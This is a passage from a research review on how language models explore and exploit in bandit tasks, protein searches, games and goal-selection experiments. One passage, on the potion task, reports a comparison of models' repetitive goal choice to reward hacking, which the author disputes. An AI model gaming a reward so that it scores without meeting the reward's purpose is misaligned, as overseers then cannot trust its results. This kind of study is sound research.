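Harris and Slivkins also tested a harder exploitation task, called a contextual bandit, in which the best action depends on a visible situation, such as the objects in a room. An average for each arm therefore no longer summarizes the record. GPT-5.2 chose worse than linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships to the data and was itself right only about 70 percent of the time. Current reasoning models can thus still do poorly with complicated records, although they read simple ones perfectly.

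A tool for running Python code helped on a smaller numerical task, where GPT-4 with the tool did better than GPT-5.2 without it. The experiment with the tool took more than six hours and cost about $70, while GPT-4 alone took under five minutes and cost a few dollars.

### New measurements or repeated ones

In an ordinary bandit, every choice earns a reward, but when a laboratory searches for a good protein, only the candidate it finally selects counts, and the measurements only provide information. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, studied how models allocate a measurement budget in a simulated search of this kind.

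Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, so there are 160,000 candidates, each with a hidden true value. The model has 15 rounds with four measurements each. Each measurement equals the true value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 7.3 percent of that value. Only 7 percent of candidates work, and if the model tries to measure one of the others, the program rejects the request and asks for a replacement. At the end the model nominates one candidate, and its score is that candidate's true value. Karim and Keon ran this task on an artificial set of values, which they call the grid, and on measured values for two proteins, GB1 and PhoQ. They scrambled the proteins' amino-acid letters so that no model could answer from memory.

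They use three measures:

re-testing share = measurements of candidates already ordered before / all measurements used

exploration loss = best value that exists − best value among the candidates measured

selection loss = best value among the candidates measured − value of the nominated candidate

The two losses add up to the total shortfall. A model that tests too few candidates has a high exploration loss, and one that chooses a candidate because of a lucky reading has a high selection loss. The table shows the results on the grid, where the starting candidate has a value of 6.87 and the best possible candidate has a value of 8.76. The guessing rule is a simple program that re-tests its current best candidate once per round and otherwise tries candidates that differ from it by one letter.

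| Agent | Reasoning setting | Re-testing share | Final value | Exploration loss | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | off | 75% | 7.62 | 1.02 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 94% | 7.70 | 1.04 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | off | 91% | 7.76 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | minimal | 44% | 7.67 | 0.93 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | minimal | 14% | 7.69 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Guessing rule | none | 24% | 7.87 | 0.67 | 0.23 |

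Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured few candidates but chose well among them, which resembles the greediness of Gemma 2 27B. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule, but in 78 percent of runs it nominated a candidate with a single reading. Karim and Keon replayed its runs with the last round spent on re-testing its top three candidates. This recovered only about 23 percent of the selection loss, because by then dozens of candidates had one reading each, too many to compare adequately with four more measurements.

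The differences in final value on the grid are small, and the comparison somewhat favors the guessing rule because Karim and Keon afterwards chose the number of re-tests that gave it the best results. Without re-tests, the rule reached 7.71, about the same as the models.

The gap on GB1 is much more convincing. The guessing rule reached 6.09, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ended at 1.12 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 0.84. In 60 measurements, Gemini tested an average of only 3.9 different candidates and DeepSeek only 2.4. GPT-6.1 Sol did best of the five models with 6.36, but it nominated the same candidate in 12 of its 30 runs, so its lead over the guessing rule is uncertain.

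Noise explains only part of the re-testing. When Karim and Keon made every reading exact without telling the models, the three heavy re-testers still used between half and nearly all of their measurements for repeats. In a separate one-round test, the instructions stated that readings were exact and the program rejected nothing. The models still used 24 to 56 percent of their choices to repeat a measurement, although a repeat could not give them new information.

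A summary of all readings, similar to the one Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-4, changed the re-testing share by less than five percentage points. A list of ten untried candidates cut re-testing on the grid by 18 to 31 points in the three models, and on GB1 it raised the final values of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 by more than three units.

Karim and Keon conclude that these models re-test because they run short of new candidates worth trying. I would be careful with that reading. → 

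A statistical model fitted to the earlier readings also ranked the candidates on the list, and this ranking did part of the search. When the three models named new candidates, the program rejected 72 percent of them, compared with 74 percent for the guessing rule. The models could find working candidates about as well as that rule but seldom named new ones. The list may have helped partly by showing the model untried names alongside a record of mostly familiar ones.

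### What extended reasoning adds

Karim and Keon also ran Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with a medium amount of reasoning. Reasoning made the models explore more. Under the two prompts tested, the re-testing share fell by 7 to 12 points, and the models measured about four to seven more candidates per run. But their final values got worse by 0.10 to 0.26, mainly because the best candidate they found was worse than before.

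*Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* separates gathering evidence from drawing conclusions, and reports that extended reasoning greatly improves the conclusions but only modestly improves the choice of what to sample. This matches the finding that GPT-5-mini reads bandit records perfectly while other recent models search poorly. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* reports that reasoning models explore about as much as people do in standard bandits with stable rewards, but adapt less well when the rewards change.

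The strongest model in these experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol, ran at its lowest reasoning setting and used no reasoning tokens in at least half of its calls, so its results are weak evidence about how it would explore with more reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro also ran at its lowest setting but sometimes wrote more than 16,000 reasoning tokens before a single round. It still usually nominated a candidate with only one reading.

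### Short runs, few repeats and the choice of prompt

A model that explores poorly can still score well in a short run. After 100 rounds of the five-arm bandit, GPT-4 with the basic prompt had a median reward of 0.63, compared with 0.55 for UCB and 0.47 for Thompson sampling, even though it was no longer choosing the best arm in half its runs. Its reward fell clearly behind theirs only in the 500-round runs. Some later experiments are shorter still. In one test by Austin and colleagues with five helpfully named arms, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had tried only three arms on average by the ninth turn and still had low regret.

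The small number of runs is a bigger problem for comparisons between prompts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues could afford only ten runs for most GPT-4 prompts. A prompt with a true failure rate of 25 percent would have no failures in ten runs about once in 18 attempts, so when several prompts are tested, one could easily look successful by luck. Their follow-up of 40 runs makes this unlikely for the winning prompt, but it doesn't help with the rest of the table, where the difference between 50 and 70 percent is two runs.

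When researchers compare several prompts, even a gain found in a large sample may not replicate. One of the six comparisons that Karim and Keon planned in advance succeeded. Telling DeepSeek V3.1 how to select its final candidate raised the final value by 0.070 over 180 pairs of runs, and the result passed a statistical correction for the number of comparisons. When they repeated the test on 120 new pairs, the gain was 0.008, which they could not distinguish from zero.

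## Experiments that change only the names of options or the sign of rewards

Renaming the arms of a bandit can change a model's play from almost perfect to almost as bad as possible, even though the rewards stay the same. Models also explore much more when every reward is negative, even if the differences between the arms have not changed. These experiments alter one feature of the prompt and hold the rest of the task fixed, so a consistent change in behavior must come from that feature.

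### The semantic bandit

Austin and colleagues use the term semantic bandit for a bandit whose definition includes the arms' names and the story around them. Theirs has three arms with mean rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and a run lasts ten rounds. The prompt describes the rewards as random, but in the main tests each arm always pays exactly its mean. The story is a plain bandit, a farmer choosing a field, or a website recommending clothes. The arms have one of four kinds of names:

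- random strings, such as "f4tjo5", which serve as the control
- sentiment words, such as "phenomenal", "typical" and "repulsive"
- ranks: "Highest Reward", "Intermediate Reward" and "Lowest Reward"
- names that call on world knowledge, such as types of farmland, or clothes that do or don't suit the weather

Each kind of name except the random strings comes in two arrangements. The helpful arrangement gives the best arm the most promising name, and the misleading one swaps the names of the best and worst arms.

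Normalized regret is regret divided by the worst possible regret. It is 0 for always choosing the best arm, 0.5 for always choosing the middle one and 1 for always choosing the worst. An agent that tries each arm once loses 0, 25 and 50 in those rounds, or 75 of a possible 500. If it then stays with the best arm, it scores 0.15, as UCB1 did. A greedy agent would do equally well, because trying an arm a second time reveals nothing new. To score much lower than 0.15 on average, a model has to skip some arms and still pick the best one, which it can do reliably only if the names help identify that arm.

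The table shows some of the results. OLMo-3.1-32B, an ordinary instruction-trained model, reasoned in writing because it was prompted to, while Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used their built-in reasoning.

| Model | Setting and names | Helpful | Misleading | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Farm, world knowledge | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| OLMo | Plain bandit, sentiment | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
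| Qwen | Plain bandit, ranks | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Qwen | Farm, world knowledge | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Qwen | Clothing, world knowledge | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Gemini | Plain bandit, ranks | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Gemini | Farm, world knowledge | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini | Clothing, world knowledge | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.15 |

OLMo and Qwen seem to fail for different reasons. In the farm setting, OLMo tried only 1.4 of the three fields on average even when their names were random strings. Its regret of 0.47 was close to the 0.5 expected from an agent that picks a field at random and never switches. With meaningful names, it tried 1.1 fields on average, whether the names were helpful or misleading. The names therefore mostly affected which field OLMo chose first, and it stayed there because it was greedy.

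Rank names reduced Qwen's exploration in the plain bandit. Qwen tried all three arms in every run when their names were random strings, but only one when the rank names were helpful and an average of 1.7 when they were misleading.

Gemini usually tried every arm, except in the clothing task with world-knowledge names. That task is slightly harder because the prompt also describes the user and the climate. Austin and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely more on names as tasks get more complex, and a test with five arms supports this. With misleading rank names in the plain bandit, Gemini's regret rose from 0.27 to 0.60, and it tried fewer than three of the five arms.

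Each figure is an average of only ten runs. When Austin and colleagues added a little noise to the rewards, OLMo's figure fell from 0.97 to 0.65, but with more noise it was 0.98. This pattern has no obvious explanation, so a difference of 0.2 or 0.3 may be due to chance, though the gap between 0.01 and 0.97 is far too large to be.

Unequal reasoning limits also weaken the comparison between models. Austin and colleagues limited OLMo and Qwen to 150 tokens of reasoning, about one short paragraph, but set no limit for Gemini. Gemini's better results could come from the model itself or from the extra room to reason.

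### Positive and negative rewards

Austin and colleagues also ran the task with mean rewards of −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the arms were unchanged, so a perfect player who knew the averages would behave identically, but the models explored much more. With misleading field names, OLMo's regret fell from 0.97 to 0.27. Qwen's fell from 0.79 to 0.17 with misleading ranks, and Gemini's fell from 0.56 to 0.27 in the misleading clothing task.

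The effect does not depend on meaningful names, since OLMo went from trying 1.4 fields to 2.8 even when the names were random strings. The extra exploration hurts performance when the names are helpful. Qwen's regret with helpful ranks rose from 0.00 to 0.15.

To separate the effect of a reward's sign from that of its size, Austin and colleagues forced the model's first choice to be the arm with the most promising name. That arm returned a single value between −2 and 2, and they checked whether the model switched arms in the next round. OLMo and Qwen switched far more often after negative values, while Gemini did so only in the clothing task with world-knowledge names. The size of the reward had no clear effect.

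Their explanation is that a model evaluates each reward relative to the scale it expects. A simple version of this idea accounts for much of the pattern. Suppose an agent expects a reward of about zero from any untried arm and always picks the arm with the highest expected reward. If its first arm gives 25, it stays, because 25 is above zero. If its first arm gives −25, both untried arms have higher expected rewards, so it tries them and then returns to the best of the three. The agent is greedy in both cases, but with negative rewards it appears to explore, and its regret is 0.15. Qwen scored between 0.15 and 0.20 in most conditions with negative rewards.

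When the rewards were 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, OLMo's regret with misleading field names was 0.55 instead of 0.97, even though all the rewards were still positive. An expectation of exactly zero therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model's expectation may be higher than zero, so that small positive rewards also fall below it.

This expectation could be rational, because the prompt never gave the range of possible rewards. An agent that has to guess the range may reasonably treat a loss as a bad sign about its first choice. The sign effect would be much harder to justify if it persisted after the prompt stated the range.

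People and models also choose differently in single decisions when the same outcome is described as lives saved or lives lost. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), extra information did not remove this effect in most of the six models, all of which answered without reasoning. The paper cites a 2026 finding by Ge and colleagues that reasoning models are largely insensitive to such wording. This suggests that longer reasoning could also weaken the sign effect, but a series of choices with numerical rewards is a different test.

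### Warnings and instructions to explore

Austin and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt. One warned that the names might be misleading, and the other combined this warning with the sentence "Make sure to explore." The table shows normalized regret under each prompt.

| Model, setting and names | Arrangement | Original prompt | Warning | Warning and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, farm, world knowledge | Helpful | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
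| OLMo, farm, world knowledge | Misleading | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, plain bandit, ranks | Helpful | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Qwen, plain bandit, ranks | Misleading | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Gemini, clothing, world knowledge | Helpful | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Gemini, clothing, world knowledge | Misleading | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The warning alone was unreliable. It nearly solved the problem for Gemini but did little for OLMo, and Qwen's regret with misleading field names rose from 0.28 to 0.45 when the warning was present. Adding the instruction made all three models try nearly every arm. When the names were helpful, this raised regret to about 0.15, the normal regret from trying each arm once.

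As Austin and colleagues point out, a model that has been told to explore no longer has to decide how much exploration is worthwhile. The instruction can also make a model explore too much. In the clothing task with random strings, Gemini tried every item even with the original prompt. Adding the warning and the instruction raised its regret from 0.15 to 0.18, so it must have gone back to items it had already found to be worse.

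Telling a model to explore may work only when it is obvious what remains to be tried. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven searches for good proteins, materials or reaction conditions, each with between 301 and 159,129 candidates. Telling the models to explore did not change any measure of exploration. In a three-arm bandit, a model can easily see which arm it has not tried, but in these searches it has to work out which of many untried candidates would be informative.

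### What accurate names are worth

Earlier work had shown how much models gain from accurate names. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024), Llama 3.1 8B sorted user requests into 150 categories, such as "calendar update". The model answered without written reasoning and was told only whether each answer was right. When the prompt kept a record of its correct answers, its accuracy rose from 9 to 84 percent over 10,000 requests. With meaningless labels, each consisting of the word "label" and a number, accuracy rose only from 1 to 28 percent.

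Monea and colleagues found that the model could still learn from rewards without meaningful labels, but did not improve when they removed the rewards as well.

Names mattered much less when there were few options. On a set of questions with six categories, the same method reached 74 percent accuracy with real labels and 79 percent with meaningless ones. This makes sense because a model can find the right label by guessing among six, but almost never among 150. The model was also poor at learning from its mistakes. When the record for the 150-category task included wrong answers as well as right ones, final accuracy was 17 percent instead of 84.

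Akke and colleagues measured how much names help newer models. One version of their prompt gave the real chemical names and properties, another kept the properties but replaced most of the names with generic labels, and a third disguised the task as a choice among unrelated words, such as car models and birds. Prior information was worth about one of the ten batches of experiments in a search, but the benefit is uncertain because the 95 percent interval ran from slightly below zero to 2.6 batches.

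Real names sometimes led the models to make worse choices. When the prompt gave the protein's name, TrpB, GPT-5.4 chose too many aromatic amino acids, even though these did worse on average. This name was accurate, unlike the misleading names in the semantic bandit.

### When trusting a name is reasonable

Austin and colleagues count any influence of a name as a departure from reward-driven choice. One objection is that names outside the laboratory are usually informative. A farmer who tests a field called "Arid Desert" as readily as one called "Productive Grassland" will usually waste seed. On this view, the misleading arrangement gives a low score to a policy that works well almost everywhere else.

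Ordinary bandit algorithms show the same pattern of gains and losses. *ParetoBandit* (2026) describes an algorithm that sends each request to one of several language models and can start with estimates of their quality. Estimates drawn from a single subject area still reduced regret. Only estimates that ranked the models in the wrong order increased it, and the increase was larger the more weight the algorithm gave them. Swapping the names of the best and worst arms creates the same kind of wrong ranking.

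Even an ideal learner pays for a confident mistake. *The Value of Mechanistic Priors in Sequential Decision Making* (2026) considers a learner that gives a probability of 1 − ε to the wrong one of K arms being the best. The least exploration it needs to correct the mistake grows with

L₀ = ln((1 − ε)(K − 1)/ε)

With three arms, L₀ is 2.9 for a learner that is 90 percent sure, 5.3 at 99 percent and 7.6 at 99.9 percent. High regret with misleading names therefore does not by itself prove that a model is irrational.

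The case for calling it a bias depends on how sure a model would have to be to leave an arm untried. Suppose that one try reveals an arm's reward, that n rounds remain, and that an untried arm is better than the current one by an amount g with probability p and otherwise worse by the same amount. Trying it changes the expected total reward by

p · n · g − (1 − p) · g

because a better arm pays off in every remaining round, while a worse one costs only a single round. Trying the arm is worthwhile if p is greater than 1/(n + 1). After the first of ten rounds, that threshold is 10 percent. With 99 rounds left, it is 1 percent.

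A model could reasonably assign a probability above 90 percent to an arm called "Highest Reward" being the best, but that is hard to justify after a warning that names may mislead. Even with the warning, Qwen tried an average of only 2.0 of the three arms when the ranks in the names were helpful and 2.4 when they were misleading. It tried 2.8 when the names were random strings, which suggests that it relied too much on the ranks. OLMo's high regret after the warning is weaker evidence of this, because OLMo also failed to explore when the names were random strings and gave it no ranks to rely on.

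Several changes to the experiment would help to separate sensible trust from bias:

| Change | Sensible use of names | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt states that the names were assigned at random | Names stop mattering | Names still matter |
| The run is much longer | The model tries more of the unpromising arms | Little changes |
| Results contradict the names | The model stops relying on the names | The model returns to the arm with the promising name |

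Austin and colleagues give an example of the third case from the misleading clothing task, in which the user lived in a cold climate. Gemini had received a reward of 25 for a flannel shirt and 50 for a midweight T-shirt, and it had not tried the tank top, which had a reward of 75. In its reasoning, it dismissed the tank top as "objectively the worst choice" for the cold. A round later it chose the flannel shirt again, arguing that the shirt suited the climate and had been tried only twice. But the flannel shirt's lower reward was a reason to doubt that warmth mattered and to try the tank top. This looks like a real bias, though we can't tell from a single run how common it is.

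Other experiments have tested whether a model's choices depend more on prior knowledge or on results. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025), randomly shuffling the results of earlier experiments barely affected the performance of instruction-trained models, which suggested that they relied mainly on prior knowledge. Newer models do use results. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) reports that every language model tested was worse at finding important genes when the results were hidden.

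Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, found that both prior knowledge and feedback influenced the choices of DeepSeek V4 Pro at its highest reasoning setting. The model had 20 trials to choose training settings for a neural network that predicts physical processes. Changing only the description of the physics doubled the typical learning rate in its first proposal. Later in the search, shuffling the scores of past trials changed its next proposal, while rewriting the same scores in scientific notation had no comparable effect.

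Akke and colleagues found that reasoning models overreact to results. A rational agent cannot predict the direction of its next change of mind, because it would already have made that change. But in the models' written reasoning, confidence in an option tended to fall if it had been high and rise if it had been low. This finding is compatible with OLMo and Qwen staying on arms with low rewards, because a model can react strongly to the results it sees and still avoid the one trial that would show that a name is misleading. The models in Akke and colleagues' experiments also kept choosing candidates similar to those already in the record.

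These newer experiments did not repeat the semantic bandit's hardest test. Akke and colleagues did not deliberately give promising names to poor options, and Chan and Mora Jimenez showed the wrong description only before the first trial. Their results therefore do not show how quickly a strong reasoning model stops relying on a misleading name.

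## Fitting models of human learning to the choices

Psychologists often study how a person learns by fitting a simple formula to the person's choices. Researchers now do the same with language models. They find the formula that best predicts a model's choices and compare its fitted numbers with people's. In simple bandit tasks, these fits suggest that models answering without written reasoning commit very firmly to an option. But the numbers depend on the details of the formula, and two agents with similar numbers can learn in quite different ways.

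### A learning rule with two parameters

The most common formula is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, which comes from research on conditioning in animals. It keeps an estimated value Q for each arm and updates it whenever the agent picks that arm and receives a reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the latest reward. A second formula, called softmax, turns the values into choices. With two arms it is

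P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

The number β is the inverse temperature. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and as β grows it picks the higher-valued arm more reliably. The experimenter sets the sampling temperature of a language model, but has to estimate β from the choices.

Suppose α is 0.1 and both values start at 0. One reward of 1 from arm A raises its value to 0.1. The table shows how likely the agent is to choose A next.

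| Results from A so far | β = 2 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward | 55% | 62% | 88% |
| One reward, then nothing | 54% | 61% | 86% |
| Ten rewards in a row | 79% | 96% | over 99.9% |

With a high β, even a slow learner sticks with an arm after a single reward, and one failure barely changes its choices. If rewards are never negative, A's value can't fall below B's starting value of 0, so this agent never prefers an untried arm.

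To fit the rule, a program searches for the α and β that make the recorded choices most probable. The two can be hard to estimate separately. After a single reward, the next choice depends only on α multiplied by β, so α = 0.4 with β = 5 also gives 88 percent. After a second reward, the original pair gives 98 percent and the new pair gives 96 percent. The choices of an agent that rarely switches arms therefore provide little evidence about either number.

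### Fixed preferences between two arms

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) fitted this rule to the choices of DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. The prompt described a space explorer looking for gold on Planet X or Planet Y. The program accepted only a one-token answer, so the models could not write out their reasoning. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds in every condition.

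In one task, both planets gave a reward with probability 0.25, so every mix of choices earned the same on average. The models came fairly close to an even split overall, but only because different runs settled on different planets. At temperature 0, a single planet received at least 80 percent of the choices in 97 percent of DeepSeek's runs, 95 percent of Gemini's and 90 percent of GPT-4.1's.

In the first round, the models almost always chose X, the planet listed first. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models amplify the effect of option order into stubborn preferences. Their evidence is stronger for stubbornness than for an effect of order. Gemini favored X overall, choosing it 61 percent of the time at temperature 0, but DeepSeek's choices were close to even. They also did not report a test with the order reversed, so the models may have preferred the letter X.

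Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024) give clearer evidence of an order effect in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, because they shuffled the options in every round. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral, all without written reasoning, and added a bonus for the first option to the softmax formula. With the fitted bonus, a model choosing between two options of equal value would pick the first one 76 percent of the time. But the fitted β was about 20 during training, so a difference in value of only 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 1, would cancel the bonus. Order therefore mattered mainly when the options had similar estimated values, as they always do in the first round of a bandit.

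In the second task of Wang and colleagues, planet X paid with probability 0.75 and planet Y with probability 0.25. At temperature 0, the models chose X in 95 to 98 percent of rounds. DeepSeek and Gemini switched after 1 or 2 percent of failures, and GPT-4.1 after 10 percent. However, X was also the planet the models tended to try first. Making Y the better planet would have been a harder test, because the models would have had to abandon their usual first choice.

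The stubbornness persisted under most changes to the sampling settings, but only two of the four combinations Wang and colleagues tested allowed much randomness. They varied the temperature and top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, added in order until their combined probability reaches p. The other two combinations had a top-p of 0.5. When nearly all the probability is on X and Y, the likelier of the two has about half of it or more, so with that top-p the program almost always picks the likelier one at any temperature.

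A high temperature also changes little if the model is nearly certain. Temperature 2 halves the logarithm of the odds, so an answer with a probability of 99.9 percent only drops to 97 percent. Gemini was the main exception. At temperature 2 in the unequal task, it chose the better planet only 65 percent of the time, and its reward fell from 74 to 50. Random switching probably caused most of this drop, since Gemini left a planet after 32 percent of its successes. The researchers attribute the drop to invalid answers, but these made up only about 2 percent of the total and would directly account for fewer than two lost rewards per run.

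The fitted learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.22 in the equal task and between 0.17 and 0.33 in the unequal one. Nearly every estimate of β was just below 5, the highest value the fit allowed. Wang and colleagues interpret this as slow learning combined with almost deterministic choice.

The limit on β makes this explanation doubtful for the equal task. An arm that gives a reward a quarter of the time has a value of about 0.25. If the other arm's value is 0 and β is 5, the rule picks the first arm only about 78 percent of the time, but DeepSeek and Gemini stayed with their planet after 97 percent of failures. The fitted rule is therefore too weak to produce such a high rate. A higher β might produce it, and so might a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of reward, which the formula leaves out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adding this tendency to the formula could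 show whether the high β is real.

### Values that depend on the original pairing

Hayes and colleagues mainly studied a different bias, in which a model values an option by how it compared with the option next to it. In one of their five tasks, eight slot machines appeared in four fixed pairs, with average payoffs of $15 and $18, $21 and $24, $27 and $30, and $33 and $36. Each pair came up 15 times, and the model saw what both machines paid.

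A model can choose well in this phase by learning roughly what each machine pays, or by learning only which machine in each pair is better. To distinguish the two, the researchers added a second phase with new pairings and no further feedback. When the $18 machine is paired with the $21 machine, a model that has learned the amounts picks the $21 machine, but a model that has learned only which machine was better in each pair picks the $18 machine, because it was the better one in its original pair and the $21 machine was the worse one in its own.

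There are 16 ways to match a former winner with a former loser, and the former winner pays more in 10 of them, so an ideal player would choose it 62.5 percent of the time. The four models chose it 72 percent of the time with an ordinary record and 93 percent of the time when the record also stated which machine had paid more in each round. Across all five tasks, this extra text raised accuracy on the original pairs from 75 to 82 percent but lowered accuracy in the second phase from 77 to 73 percent.

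To measure the bias, Hayes and colleagues changed the reward that enters the learning rule:

value = (1 − ω) × absolute value + ω × relative value

The absolute value scales a payoff from 0 to 1 across the range of all payoffs so far. In a pair, the relative value is 1 for the higher payoff in the round and 0 for the lower. Payoffs in this task ran from about $12 to $39, so $18 has an absolute value of 0.22 and $21 has 0.33. Any ω above 0.1 puts the $18 machine ahead. Averaged over models and tasks, the fitted ω was 0.13 with the ordinary record and 0.26 with the comparisons.

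According to the fits, the language model also learned faster from results that confirmed its choice (a learning rate of 0.48) than from results that contradicted it (0.17). This would make it more likely to keep choosing an early favorite after bad results.

These models are old, and there seems to be no published replication with newer ones. Longer reasoning might remove the bias, since in earlier work by the same researchers, telling models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing nearly eliminated it. The wording of the record also greatly affects the bias. Gemma 7B, which had only been pretrained, chose former winners 61 percent of the time with the ordinary record, about as often as an ideal player, and 91 percent of the time with the comparisons.

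### People and models on the same bandits

Wang and colleagues' formula cannot separate a preference for rewarding arms from a habit of repeating choices. *Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, uses one that can. It gives each arm a score and applies softmax to the scores:

score = β × (Q + φS + ρ if the arm was the last choice)

Here S is the agent's uncertainty about the arm's average reward. A positive φ means directed exploration, in which the agent seeks out uncertain arms, much as UCB does. A low β means random exploration. A positive ρ means the agent tends to repeat its last choice, regardless of the rewards.

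The researchers compared people with GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and with reasoning models including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The first task had two arms with stable rewards and lasted ten rounds. People and models all did well, and their regret differed by about one bad choice. The models without extended reasoning chose about as randomly as people but showed less directed exploration and less repetition. Reasoning increased directed exploration, which exceeded the human level in o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

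If language models simply repeated themselves, ρ should have been higher for them than for people. Their low repetition makes this a less likely explanation for the rigidity that Wang and colleagues found, though the two studies used different models and prompts.

The second task had four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. An arm that was poor 50 rounds ago may have improved, so it helps to check neglected arms from time to time. But φ was negative for every language model, even with reasoning, which means they avoided the arms they knew least about. Their tendency to pick the best-looking arm typically peaked around round 50 and then fluctuated, while people's stayed fairly steady. UCB had a similar early peak because it is designed for stable rewards.

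People had the lowest regret in this task. Reasoning greatly reduced the models' regret and brought it close to the human level in some cases, even though φ stayed negative. A model can therefore do nearly as well as people without exploring as they do. Each language model played only 15 runs of this task, but Zhang and colleagues reach the same general conclusions in the journal version of their paper.

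### Exploration in an open-ended game

In a bandit task, all the options are available from the start. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used *Little Alchemy 2*, a video game in which players must discover new options. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to create others. The game has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

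Over 500 rounds, Llama 3.1 8B found an average of 9 elements, Llama 3.1 70B found 25, and GPT-4o found 35. People found 42. The reasoning model o1 found 177, and DeepSeek-R1 came close to the human average.

The researchers then measured how two features of an element affected a player's choices: uncertainty, which is higher for elements the player has rarely used, and empowerment, the number of further discoveries an element makes possible. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements, while "alien" leads to one. People gave weight to both features. The Llama models and GPT-4o gave almost no weight to empowerment, while o1 gave it more weight than people did. Raising the temperature made the models without extended reasoning try more new combinations, but most of these failed.

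These results suggest that the weaker models favored novelty regardless of where it might lead. But o1's lead may not come entirely from better exploration. Recipes for this game are easy to find online, and a model that had memorized some of them would also appear to favor elements with many uses.

Pan and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to reason step by step, avoid repeats and think ahead. With these instructions, it averaged 43 elements, about the same as people, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The main experiment had only five runs per setting, so a comparison of this kind could easily miss a real gain.

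### Choosing a goal

In all these experiments, the player is given a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) lets players choose their own. In each round, the player picks one of six potions to make and then guesses its recipe, a sequence of two or four ingredients. After 144 rounds of free choice, players take a surprise test on all six recipes.

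The table compares 175 people with five language models, each of which played 50 times. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning. Centaur is a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate human choices.

| Player | Chose the same potion as in the previous round | Correct recipes during free choice | Correct recipes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 70% | 99% |
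| GPT-5 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Centaur | 35% | 26% | 17% |

A player who knows one of the six recipes scores 17 percent in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B therefore typically found one recipe and kept using it. Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, earning rewards in a way that defeats their purpose. The comparison seems too harsh, because the instructions never asked the player to learn all six recipes. Making a known potion every time is a reasonable way to succeed in as many rounds as possible.

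Claude Sonnet 4.5's behavior is harder to defend, because it kept choosing the same potion while almost always failing to make it. Greediness cannot explain this, since there was almost no success to exploit. Claude chose the first potion on the list most often in all 50 runs, so the order of the options probably influenced its choices. When the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves, its success rate rose to 45 percent, but it still repeated the same goal in 96 percent of rounds.

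Written reasoning of up to 100 words helped some models more than others. With it, Qwen3 32B repeated its previous goal 69 percent of the time instead of 94, and its test score doubled to 38 percent. GPT-5 repeated its goal more often than before, in 98 percent of rounds, and scored 32 percent in the test. The researchers also had GPT-5.4, set to medium reasoning, play through a website like the one people had used. It repeated its goal 84 percent of the time and scored 18 percent in the test. A newer model with more reasoning therefore showed the same pattern, though trouble operating the website may have contributed.

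In another task, players filled each fishing net with one kind of animal and lost their progress if they switched to another kind. People persisted with a net for longer than was optimal. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did, and GPT-5 persisted more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up on a net in only 10 of its 40 runs, once in each of those 10. The order of the offers changed in every round, so a preference for the first option can't explain this persistence.

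### What a good fit leaves open

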